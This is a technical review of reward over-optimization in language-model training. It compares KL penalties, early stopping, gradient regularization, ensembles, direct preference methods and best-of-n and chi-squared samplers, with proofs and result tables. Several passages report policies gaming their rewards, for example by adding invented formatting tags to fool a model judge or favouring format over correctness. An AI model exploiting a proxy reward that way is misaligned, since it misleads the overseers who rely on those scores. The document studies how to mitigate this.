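Ackermann and colleagues found in 2026 that unpenalized runs did worse than runs with a KL penalty at all three model sizes. Their comparison was close to stopping each unpenalized run at its best point, which should lose nothing if early stopping gives the same gold reward as a KL penalty, as the 2022 penalty sweep suggested.

### Early stopping with and without a penalty

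They trained models from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 family on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of written instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, replaced human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model and later judged the policies by choosing between each policy's answer and the dataset's answer, so the win rates below are against the dataset's answers, not samples from the reference policy. They optimized the policies with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training.

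| Method | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

At the smallest size, the unpenalized run ended no better than the starting policy, so early stopping only prevented a loss. At 3B parameters, the unpenalized run gained 18 points, but the penalized run gained 26.

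The comparison is somewhat biased towards the penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues reported the best of five values of β for the two smaller models and the best of two for the largest, while an unpenalized run has no β to tune. The best of several noisy runs tends to look better than it is. This is unlikely to explain the 3B result, however, because if the penalty had no effect, the standard deviation between runs would have to be about 15 points for the better of two runs to beat a single run by 8.6 points on average.

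A larger weakness is that the unpenalized result comes from one run per model size. For the three separate pipelines at 1.5B, the researchers report only the regularized methods, and training with the KL penalty reached 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. That 13.4-point range is larger than the 5.9-point gap between penalized and unpenalized training in the one pipeline with both results.

The optimizer may explain part of the disagreement with the 2022 result. That experiment used PPO, whose clipping regularized even the runs without a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues made only one update per batch, so the policy they updated was always the one that had generated the samples, and clipping never took effect. Apart from early stopping, only the learning rate and a cap on the size of each gradient limited how far the policy could move in their unpenalized runs.

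Gao and colleagues compared gold rewards at equal KL divergence, while the AlpacaFarm results compare win rates at whatever divergence each run had reached when it stopped. Without reward–KL curves for the AlpacaFarm runs, we can't tell whether the unpenalized policies follow a lower curve than the penalized ones or move along the same curve so quickly that the checkpoints miss its peak.

Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty at every size and in all three pipelines, although it puts no limit on the distance from the reference policy. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective:

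E_π[r(y)] − γ · ‖∇E_π[r(y)]‖²

where γ sets the strength. This steers training towards policies whose expected proxy reward changes little when the network's weights change slightly. The reasoning is that two nearly identical answers should have nearly the same true reward. If the proxy gives them very different scores, at least one score must be wrong, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is suspect.

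To apply the method, the researchers compute the gradient, move the weights a short distance along it, and compute the gradient again on the same answers. They use the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. In one set of runs, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

The proof behind the method assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, so it doesn't directly apply to text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a broad region where the proxy is consistently wrong. An example might be a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores on every topic.

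### Resets and fixed penalties at equal KL

Ackermann and colleagues tested the equivalence between steps and β more directly on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, so they could plot gold reward against KL divergence.

One test compares fixed KL penalties with periodically resetting the reference policy. With exact optimization, i rounds at penalty β, with a reset after each, produce the same policy as one run at β/i. But for a 1-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, resets gave a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence than any fixed β tested.

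Ackermann and colleagues also tried a schedule that keeps the original reference and lowers the penalty to β/i in round i. If every round converged, this schedule would have the same optimum in each round as resetting the reference. The schedule did better than a fixed β but not as well as resets. They suggest that a reset helps because its penalty keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original reference does not.

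The next table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's summaries to the human-written ones, with β tuned for each method.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped the smallest models most and made no real difference for Qwen 1.5B. On AlpacaFarm they did about as well as a fixed reference at the two smaller sizes and worse at 3B. The advantage on TL;DR therefore doesn't hold in general, but it does show that methods with the same theoretical optimum can reach different gold rewards in practice.

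Longer rounds between resets gave a better reward–KL curve in runs of 1,500 steps, but became impractical at 400 steps per round. The proxy reward levels off partway through each round. After that, the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's current answers, and the next round starts with this improved accuracy.

More steps within a round therefore improved the policy in ways the proxy reward did not reflect. Ending each round as soon as the proxy reward levelled off would have lost some of this improvement, even though in the idealized case extra steps near the penalized optimum barely change the policy.

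### Why some labs dropped the KL term

According to Ackermann and colleagues, labs that use rule-based rewards have dropped the KL penalty so that the policy can move further from its starting point. They cite the open language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples, and Kimi K2 as a model that kept the penalty for stability. Dropping the penalty also saves a pass through the reference model on every batch.

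Their own runs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, show when this is a good idea. They trained the same models with two rewards for correctness. One was a rule that checked the final answer, and the other was a score from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the problem, the correct solution and the policy's answer. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the trained policies answered correctly.

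| Method | Rule, 0.5B policy | Rule, 1.5B policy | Model judge, 0.5B policy | Model judge, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the model judge, removing the penalty left the larger policy far below its starting accuracy. In the judge runs without regularization, the policies got undeserved rewards by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct solution.

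The eight points lost under the rule probably came from the penalty slowing or distorting training over a limited number of steps, rather than from the optimum it defines. A correct answer earned a reward of 2 and β was 0.05, so the exact tilted policy would multiply the odds of a correct answer over an equally well-formatted wrong one by e^(2/0.05), or e⁴⁰. Its accuracy would be close to 100% on any problem that the starting policy had a realistic chance of solving. The researchers also carried β over from their earlier experiments without tuning it, so a smaller penalty might have lost fewer points.

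The table gives accuracy at the end of training, so these results don't show that a KL penalty beats early stopping with a model judge. In the unpenalized run of the smaller model, accuracy peaked quite early and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. Stopping at the peak would have avoided at least some of the drop in accuracy. But the designers could detect the peak only because they had the rule to check the answers.

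A rule-based reward can also go wrong if it includes terms other than correctness. In the GSM8K runs, following the required format was worth up to 3 points, more than a correct answer. Without regularization, the smaller model optimized the format at the expense of accuracy. Gradient regularization led to slightly worse formatting but more correct answers.

Even under a rule-based reward, stopping earlier might have helped. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Ackermann and colleagues divided the test questions into five groups by initial accuracy. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest group kept rising, from 87.0% at step 250 to 87.9% at the end.

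Without gradient regularization, the simple average over the five groups was 55.0% at step 250, 55.1% at step 500 and 54.0% at step 1,000. With it, the average rose from 55.3% at step 250 to 56.5% at step 1,000. Stopping the unregularized run at step 500 would have recovered a little under half of the final gap. The differences are small, though, and the researchers don't report repeated runs for this comparison.

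### The best checkpoint or the last one

Many studies report the reward at the end of a fixed amount of training instead of at its peak. This can reverse which method looks better.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated much of the 2022 experiment with open models. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy against smaller reward models by best-of-n, PPO, and PPO with a KL penalty. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, to imitate how often human annotators disagree.

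They took n up to 12,500, which is a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the usual formula. Even in that range, over-optimization by best-of-n was hard to see without label noise. Reaching this n for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end GPU, so computing time limits n to well below the 60,000 samples that OpenAI used.

PPO over-optimized much more readily. With noisy labels and a single reward model, only a penalty of β = 0.2 stopped the gold reward from falling, and it significantly reduced performance. A shared gold curve would produce roughly this result, since a penalty strong enough to prevent any decline can also keep the policy from reaching the peak. But Coste and colleagues did not compare penalized and early-stopped policies at equal divergence, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 2022 overlap.

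They obtained better results by training five reward models on the same data and scoring each answer by the lowest of the five scores, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimization in PPO without a noticeable loss of performance. The gold reward also stayed near its best level when they extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, and they concluded that such ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

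Coste and colleagues' KL values for PPO and best-of-n can't be plotted on the same axis. For PPO, they average half the squared log-ratio, which is less noisy than averaging the log-ratio itself and never negative. This estimate is accurate for small changes in the policy but can be much too high for large ones. A mean square is at least the square of the mean, so if the log-ratio covers the whole response, a true divergence of K nats gives an estimate of at least K²/2. They cut most PPO plots off at an estimate of 150, which would then correspond to a true divergence of at most 17.3 nats.

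Wang and colleagues (2026) compared methods at their best checkpoints instead. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL penalty, tracked its gold reward with a separate reward model, and averaged five runs of each method. The table gives each method's highest gold reward, along with the proxy reward and KL divergence at that point. Gold reward is measured as improvement over the starting policy.

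| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at peak | KL at peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Here the ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and data, and they also compared the methods at different points in training. An ensemble that prevents a late decline has an advantage when the comparison is made after a fixed number of steps. If designers can stop at the peak, that protection matters less, and any improvement that the ensemble suppresses counts against it. A designer who can't observe the gold reward is probably closer to the situation that Coste and colleagues tested.

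The two worst-case methods allow for a range of possible errors in the reward model. One protects the policy's reward in the worst case, while the other, which Wang and colleagues propose, limits how far the policy falls behind the best policy for whichever reward is correct. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence with both methods, reaching 0.79 with the first and 1.43 with the second.

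PPO and GRPO optimized the same proxy reward from the same starting policy, yet GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence more than 40% higher than PPO's. Both peaks were well beyond the 10 nats that OpenAI gave as typical in 2022. A stopping point in nats therefore doesn't carry over reliably, even between two similar optimizers.

### Methods that train directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known of the direct alignment methods, which need no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the tilted policy to express the reward as r(y) = β·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] plus a constant. It then trains the policy so that this implied reward predicts which answer people preferred.

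*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β and three sizes of Pythia model. Across these runs, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with weak penalties did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then declined as their divergence kept growing. Both β and the number of training steps therefore affected how much the policies over-optimized.

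β isn't enough on its own, partly because the training loss can have many minima. The paper gives an example with three possible answers and contradictory data, in which one person prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too, no matter how much probability it gives to C, an answer that nobody compared. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and, in the limit, (0, 0, 1) both minimize the loss.

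This is true for every β. If the reference policy is uniform, the two solutions have KL divergences of 0.41 and 1.10 nats from it, and increasing β does not favor the nearer one. Which solution training reaches depends on where training starts, how the network generalizes and when training stops. In the penalized objective used for RLHF, by contrast, the KL term depends on the probability of every answer, so the optimum is unique.

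The researchers fitted their results with the logarithmic formula from 2022 for reinforcement learning, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL, the form that fitted best-of-n in 2022, did about as well as the logarithmic formula. The results therefore don't favour the logarithmic formula over the second quadratic, and a good fit to either is weak evidence of which method produced the policy.

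The smallest model diverged the most and began to over-optimize almost at once, while the largest, when trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. In the 2022 experiment, where the proxy was a separate model of fixed size, the larger policy over-optimized about as much as the smaller one. In direct alignment, the policy also supplies the implied reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

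### Choosing actions from recorded data

In control tasks, researchers often apply best-of-n at every step. They sample N actions from a policy cloned from the data and choose the one with the highest learned value, an estimate of the total future reward.

In *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) trace the approach to Batch-Constrained Q-learning, a 2019 method by Fujimoto and colleagues. It aims to choose the best action among those in the data, but Xiao and colleagues point out that an imperfect clone can still propose actions that are not in the data.

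Xiao and colleagues propose a rule called the *in-sample softmax*. It gives each action in the data a probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where q is the learned value and τ a temperature, regardless of how often the action occurred. The usual KL penalty multiplies exp(q/τ) by the action's frequency. They report that a KL penalty can do poorly when the data come from a weak policy, because good actions may then be rare.

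These rules differ in how they treat a rare action. Suppose, for example, that actions A, B and C make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the data and have learned values of 0, 1 and 2.

| Rule | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL from the data policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Best of 10 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| Best of 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 3.14 |
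| In-sample softmax, τ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 3.83 |

If C is the best action, the in-sample softmax selects it most often, and best-of-10 usually misses it. But C could also be a mistake by the clone, an action that never occurred in the data and whose value the model overestimates. In that case, best-of-10 still selects C 10% of the time, best-of-100 63%, and the KL penalty 26%. The KL penalty selects it more often than best-of-10 even though their divergences are almost the same. An exact in-sample softmax would exclude C.

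In control tasks, N can also affect the learned values. Many methods train the value of an action on the reward it received plus the highest estimated value among the actions considered at the next step. If N equally good actions are considered, and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this highest estimate is too high by 1.54σ on average for N = 10 and by 2.51σ for N = 100.

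The next update builds on that overestimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, which weights each later reward 1% less than the one before, a bias of 1.54σ at every step can grow to about 150σ. This is only a rough illustration, because real errors aren't independent. But these methods can select on the errors at every update, whereas best-of-n sampling from a language model with a fixed reward model does so once.

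One-step policy improvement, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues studied in 2021, avoids this feedback. It estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, without maximizing over actions, and then optimizes a new policy against those estimates once. The number of improvement steps is thus another strength parameter, which this method sets to one.

According to Hu and colleagues, the 2021 study found that repeated improvement often ran into difficulties, which it attributed mainly to the high variance of estimating a new policy's value from old data. Hu and colleagues had similar problems with the plain version of their own repeated method.

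In theory, more rounds should help. For a policy stored as a table, Hu and colleagues prove that the gap to the best policy covered by the data is at most

√(2·log|A| / t) / (1 − γ)²

after t rounds with a suitably chosen penalty, where |A| is the number of actions and γ here is the discount factor. With four actions and γ = 0.9, this bound is 16.7 after 100 rounds and 1.7 after 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 10, so the guarantee is empty for the first few hundred rounds. It also assumes exact values, and errors in those values are what cause trouble in practice.

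The choice of reference policy also mattered. Hu and colleagues took four datasets of simulated walking and hopping and cloned three reference policies from each, using the best, middle or worst 5% of the recorded trajectories. Policies trained with a penalty towards a reference performed at least as well as that reference, but the best reference gave the best final policy.

Cloning only the best 5% of trajectories is a form of selection. If the clone were exact, its trajectories would have a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the full dataset, about the same as with best-of-54 sampling. A KL penalty towards the clone doesn't include those 3 nats, so the final policy can be further from the original data than the penalty coefficient alone would indicate.

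### When the reward comes from demonstrations

The data in these control experiments include the true reward for every recorded action, so the learner has to extrapolate only to other actions and to long-term consequences. With a reward inferred from demonstrations, even the scores of recorded actions are estimates. The designers then can't select the best 5% of trajectories by true reward, and one-step improvement would start from uncertain values.

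Best-of-n can also improve less on a policy cloned from good demonstrations. Suppose each draw from the cloned policy is a good action with probability 0.9 and a bad one otherwise. If the inferred reward ranks good actions above bad ones, best-of-n returns a bad action only when all n draws are bad. If it ranks bad actions above good ones, best-of-n returns a bad action whenever at least one draw is bad.

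| n | Bad actions if the ranking is right | Bad actions if the ranking is reversed | Probability of a right ranking needed to beat the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 19% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 34% | 71% |
| 10 | about 0% | 65% | 85% |

Increasing n from 4 to 10 prevents almost no additional mistakes if the reward is right, but nearly doubles the number of mistakes if it is wrong. With a weaker clone that chooses well only half the time, the gain from a right reward equals the loss from a wrong one for every n, so any ranking that is more likely right than wrong is worth using. The better the demonstrations, the more confident designers need to be in the inferred reward before they choose a large n.

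The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues come closest to testing this, since some of their reward models learned from demonstrations as well as comparisons. But the agents that exploited the frozen reward models could keep playing the game, so the experiments isolate the error in the reward. A fully offline learner would also have to estimate the consequences of its actions from the recorded data.

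## Why equal KL does not mean equal risk

Over-optimization began at different KL divergences in these experiments, even for optimizers as similar as PPO and GRPO. One theoretical reason to expect this is that KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a policy makes a few rare outputs far more likely. The damage from an overrated output depends on its new probability and on how much the proxy overrates it, and the proxy can greatly overrate outputs that hardly ever occur in the data.

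### Bounding the gap between proxy and true reward

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy reward on samples from the reference policy, and write w(y) for the density ratio. Under the optimized policy, the proxy overstates the true reward r* by E_ref[w·(r − r*)] on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

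gap ≤ ε · √(E_ref[w²])

The mean squared density ratio, E_ref[w²], is one plus the chi-squared divergence. For best-of-n it is at most n²/(2n−1), which gives

gap ≤ ε · n/√(2n−1)

With ε = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.15 at n = 4, 0.29 at n = 16 and 0.57 at n = 64. Quadrupling n roughly doubles this bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible gap, by n = 200 and is uninformative for larger n.

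The mean squared density ratio is at least e^KL, but KL divergence sets no upper limit on it. The policies below all have a KL divergence of 3.17 nats.

| Policy | Mean squared density ratio | Largest possible gap for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the top 4.2% | 24 | 0.49 |
| Best-of-64 | 32 | 0.57 |
| Tilted policy, Gaussian proxy reward | 572 | 2.39 |

A single exploit can produce a difference of this size. Suppose the proxy overrates one output, the exploit, by 4.8 and scores every other output correctly. The reference policy produces the exploit once in 2,290 samples, so ε is again 0.1. Assume all outputs have nearly the same true reward, with no exact ties. The tilted policy with β = 0.62 returns the exploit half the time, so its average proxy reward overstates the true reward by 2.4, the most that the bound allows. Best-of-64 returns the exploit 2.8% of the time, which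 gives an overstatement of 0.13. Both policies are 3.17 nats from the reference.

The value of ε has to come from fresh reference samples, because the error on the reward model's training data is usually too low. It also has to measure error against the true reward, including any mistakes that all the labellers share.

The bound is often loose, because the gap equals the bound only if the proxy's error is proportional to the density ratio. For best-of-64 with ε = 0.1, the error would have to be 1.13 at the top of the ranking and only 0.04 at the 95th percentile. If the true reward is instead Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap is about 0.02.

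### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how well any method can do with an imperfect reward model if it can draw samples from π_ref and see their proxy scores and probabilities. A method's *regret* is how far its true reward falls below that of a comparator policy, such as the best possible one.

Their *coverage coefficient* C is the mean squared density ratio of the comparator to the reference policy, averaged over the reference policy's answers. For example, if 5% of reference answers are correct and the comparator samples only from those, C is 20. A large C means the reference policy rarely produces the answers the comparator would choose.

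They prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a problem with reward error ε and a comparator with coverage at most C where the regret is at least

¼ · ε · √C

With ε = 0.1, this regret is 0.1 for C = 16 and 0.25 for C = 100. More samples can't remove it, because it comes from errors in the proxy. This is a worst case, and a method may do much better on a particular problem.

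For best-of-n, with rewards between 0 and R, they prove that the regret is at most a constant multiple of

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + ε · √n

once n is large enough relative to C. The first term reflects good outputs that the n draws miss. Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely, and by Markov's inequality the comparator gives at most C/n of its probability to outputs that it has promoted more than that. The second term is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound again, apart from a constant. It grows with n because selection favours outputs that the proxy overrates.

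The two terms balance when n is about (R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order (R·C·ε²·log(R/ε))^(1/3). If we ignore the unknown constants and take R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, n is about 280 and the regret is 0.17. The best achievable regret is of order ε·√C, which is 0.03 for the same values. Making the reward model ten times more accurate would reduce the regret of best-of-n by a factor of four and the best achievable regret by a factor of ten.

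This gap comes from best-of-n itself, not from a loose proof. Huang and colleagues show that for every n there is a problem with good coverage where best-of-n has regret of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. So even a designer who knows both ε and C can't pick an n that reaches the optimal rate on all such problems.

Best-of-n comes close to the optimum under a stricter condition, *uniform coverage*, which uses the comparator's largest density ratio, C∞, instead of its average, C. If n is about C∞·log(R/ε), the regret is at most of order ε·√(C∞·log(R/ε)). When the comparator samples only from the correct 5% of answers, C and C∞ are both 20, so best-of-n is worse than the optimum by little more than a logarithmic factor. But if a comparator gives 1% of its probability to an output that it makes 1,000 times as likely as the reference policy does, and otherwise samples much like that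 policy, C is about 11 and C∞ is 1,000. Matching that comparator exactly would take an n in the thousands, which would increase exposure to reward error.

A larger n makes the draws more likely to include good answers, but it also gives the proxy's mistakes more influence.

### Penalizing chi-squared divergence instead

Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs with a sampler they call InferenceTimePessimism. It aims for the policy that maximizes the proxy reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence (they define the divergence with an additional factor of ½). Setting the derivative to zero gives

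π(y) = π_ref(y) · max{(r(y) − r₀)/β, 0}

where the cut-off r₀ makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio rises in a straight line with the reward, and outputs that score below r₀ get no probability.

The sampler approximates this policy in four steps:

1. Draw N outputs from π_ref and score them.
2. Choose r₀ so that max{(r − r₀)/β, 0} averages 1 over the sample.
3. Compute the largest density ratio possible, M = (R − r₀)/β.
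4. Go through a new set of draws, accept each with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M, and return the first one accepted. If N draws all fail, return one more reference sample.

In the first section's example, answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.5, the cut-off is 0.2 and the density ratios are 0, 1.6 and 3.6. The sampler rejects A, accepts B 44% of the time and always accepts C. It needs 3.6 draws on average.

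| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Tilted policy, same KL | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.47 | 0.37 |

As in the earlier comparison with best-of-2, the tilted policy does worse only because the proxy overrates C.

For the exact chi-squared policy, and for the sampler once N is large enough, the regret is at most a constant multiple of

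ε·√C + β·C + ε²/β

Choosing β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal and matches the lower bound up to a constant. N only has to be at least on the order of R/β times a logarithm. Additional samples can still reduce performance that started above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives a reason to prefer a chi-squared penalty to a KL penalty, since the chi-squared penalty directly limits the quantity that multiplies the reward error. The chi-squared penalty also keeps density ratios small. If R/β is 10, an output can become up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under a KL penalty, but at most 11 times as likely under a chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, on some problems, no β gives the KL-penalized policy the optimal guarantee.

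Best-of-n behaves much like a policy optimized with a chi-squared penalty when reward is measured by its quantile u. The density ratio of best-of-2 to the reference policy is 2u, which is linear in u, so best-of-2 is exactly the chi-squared optimum for the reward u with β = ½. Best-of-64 has a win rate of 98.5% against the reference policy, and the best policy with the same chi-squared divergence reaches 98.6%. But best-of-n uses only the ranks of the rewards, so when all answers to a prompt score nearly the same, it still moves as far from the reference policy as on any other prompt, while a chi-squared sampler that uses the raw rewards stays close to it.

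Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and resampled from them. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the reference policy, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models in order of size. Best-of-n used n = 8,192, and the chi-squared sampler used the same budget and the best β.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, chi-squared | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, chi-squared |
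|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The chi-squared sampler did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margins of error, which are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 on the others. The clearest gain came with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n ended below the reference policy. The comparison also favours the chi-squared sampler because the researchers tuned β but not n. The results show that tuning β protects against too large an n, but not whether it beats choosing n well. The researchers suspect that the differences are small because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, so C equals C∞ and best-of-n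 should do well.

The designers have replaced one unknown with another, because the ideal β depends on ε and C, and an offline designer knows neither. But they can use as much computation as they like without weakening the regularization.

### When smoothing helps

Soft best-of-n chooses among its samples at random, with weights proportional to exp(λ·r), so it also separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* analyses its regret after converting both rewards to quantiles under π_ref, which lie between 0 and 1.

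No output then becomes more than n/(1 + (n−1)·exp(−λ)) times as likely. For n = 64 and λ = 1, the limit is 2.6. The mean squared density ratio can't exceed the largest density ratio, so with ε = 0.1 the gap is at most 0.16, compared with 0.57 for ordinary best-of-64. But selection is much weaker, with a proxy win rate of about 0.58 instead of 0.98.

The paper's regret bound uses an error measure e_λ that depends on the smoothing:

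e_λ² = (1/λ) · log E_ref[exp(λ·(r − r*)²)]

For small λ this is close to the ordinary mean squared error. As λ grows, it approaches the square of the largest error on any output. The regret compared with the best policy is at most

e_λ · (√Ĉ + √C*) + √(2·log(1 + (Ĉ−1)/n)) + log(C*)/λ

where C* is one divided by the reference probability of the truly best outputs, and Ĉ is the same for the outputs that the proxy ranks highest. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit of infinite λ, where the last term disappears and the largest error e_∞ replaces e_λ.

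With many samples, smoothing lowers the bound when log(C*)/λ is less than (e_∞ − e_λ)·(√Ĉ + √C*). This happens when the proxy is usually accurate but badly wrong on a few outputs. With a perfect proxy, smoothing only adds log(C*)/λ to the bound.

A smaller upper bound on regret doesn't guarantee smaller regret, and the bounds here are very loose. In one of the paper's numerical examples, 5% of outputs are optimal, the proxy mislabels 5% of outputs and n is 256. The bounds are 9.3 for ordinary best-of-n and 5.2 for soft best-of-n at its best λ, although regret can't exceed 1. Unlike the result of Huang and colleagues, this bound doesn't grow with n, but √Ĉ can be enormous for a language model whose top-scoring answer is extremely rare.

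The experiments support this more directly. The researchers sampled up to 256 responses per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o rate how harmless the chosen responses were. With a weak reward model, the ratings fell at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline. The differences were only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1, and they chose λ by grid search. They found that the chi-squared sampler performed comparably but was harder to implement and tune.

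### Errors with heavy tails

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is uninformative if ε is infinite, and nearly so if ε is finite but the density ratios are huge. Heavy-tailed errors can cause either problem. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx), so extreme values are rare but not negligible. A Gaussian distribution is light-tailed.

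*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, then for any M and any δ > 0, some policy has an expected proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below δ. If the true reward is light-tailed, then as the KL divergence of such policies goes to zero, their expected true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

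The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to about c/t, for a constant c. Suppose the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.87. The policy raises the probability of an error above t to 10/t and otherwise leaves the relative probabilities unchanged.

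| Threshold t | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in proxy reward | Mean squared density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 10⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 | 10⁶ |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 15 | 10⁷ |

The proxy reward rises by 15 in every row and the true reward doesn't change. As the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, the mean squared density ratio grows, so a chi-squared penalty would rule out these policies.

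Best-of-n can't produce them either, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, and even the first makes some outputs ten million times as likely. This limit also means that the average size of the error is at most n times its average under the reference policy, even if ε is infinite. In this example, best-of-64 would raise the average error by only 3.9 if it ranked outputs by their error alone.

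The cap limits how much the proxy can overstate the true reward, but it doesn't ensure any true gain. Kwa and colleagues also consider sampling from the reference policy until the proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. Best-of-n is equivalent to using a random threshold that tends to rise with n, so under the same conditions its true gain also shrinks to zero as n grows.

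Light-tailed errors are less damaging if they are independent of the true reward. The factor exp(r/β) is then the product of an error term and a true-reward term, so the tilted policy favours good outputs exactly as much as it would with a perfect proxy. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward of the penalized optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero, if the true reward has no upper bound.

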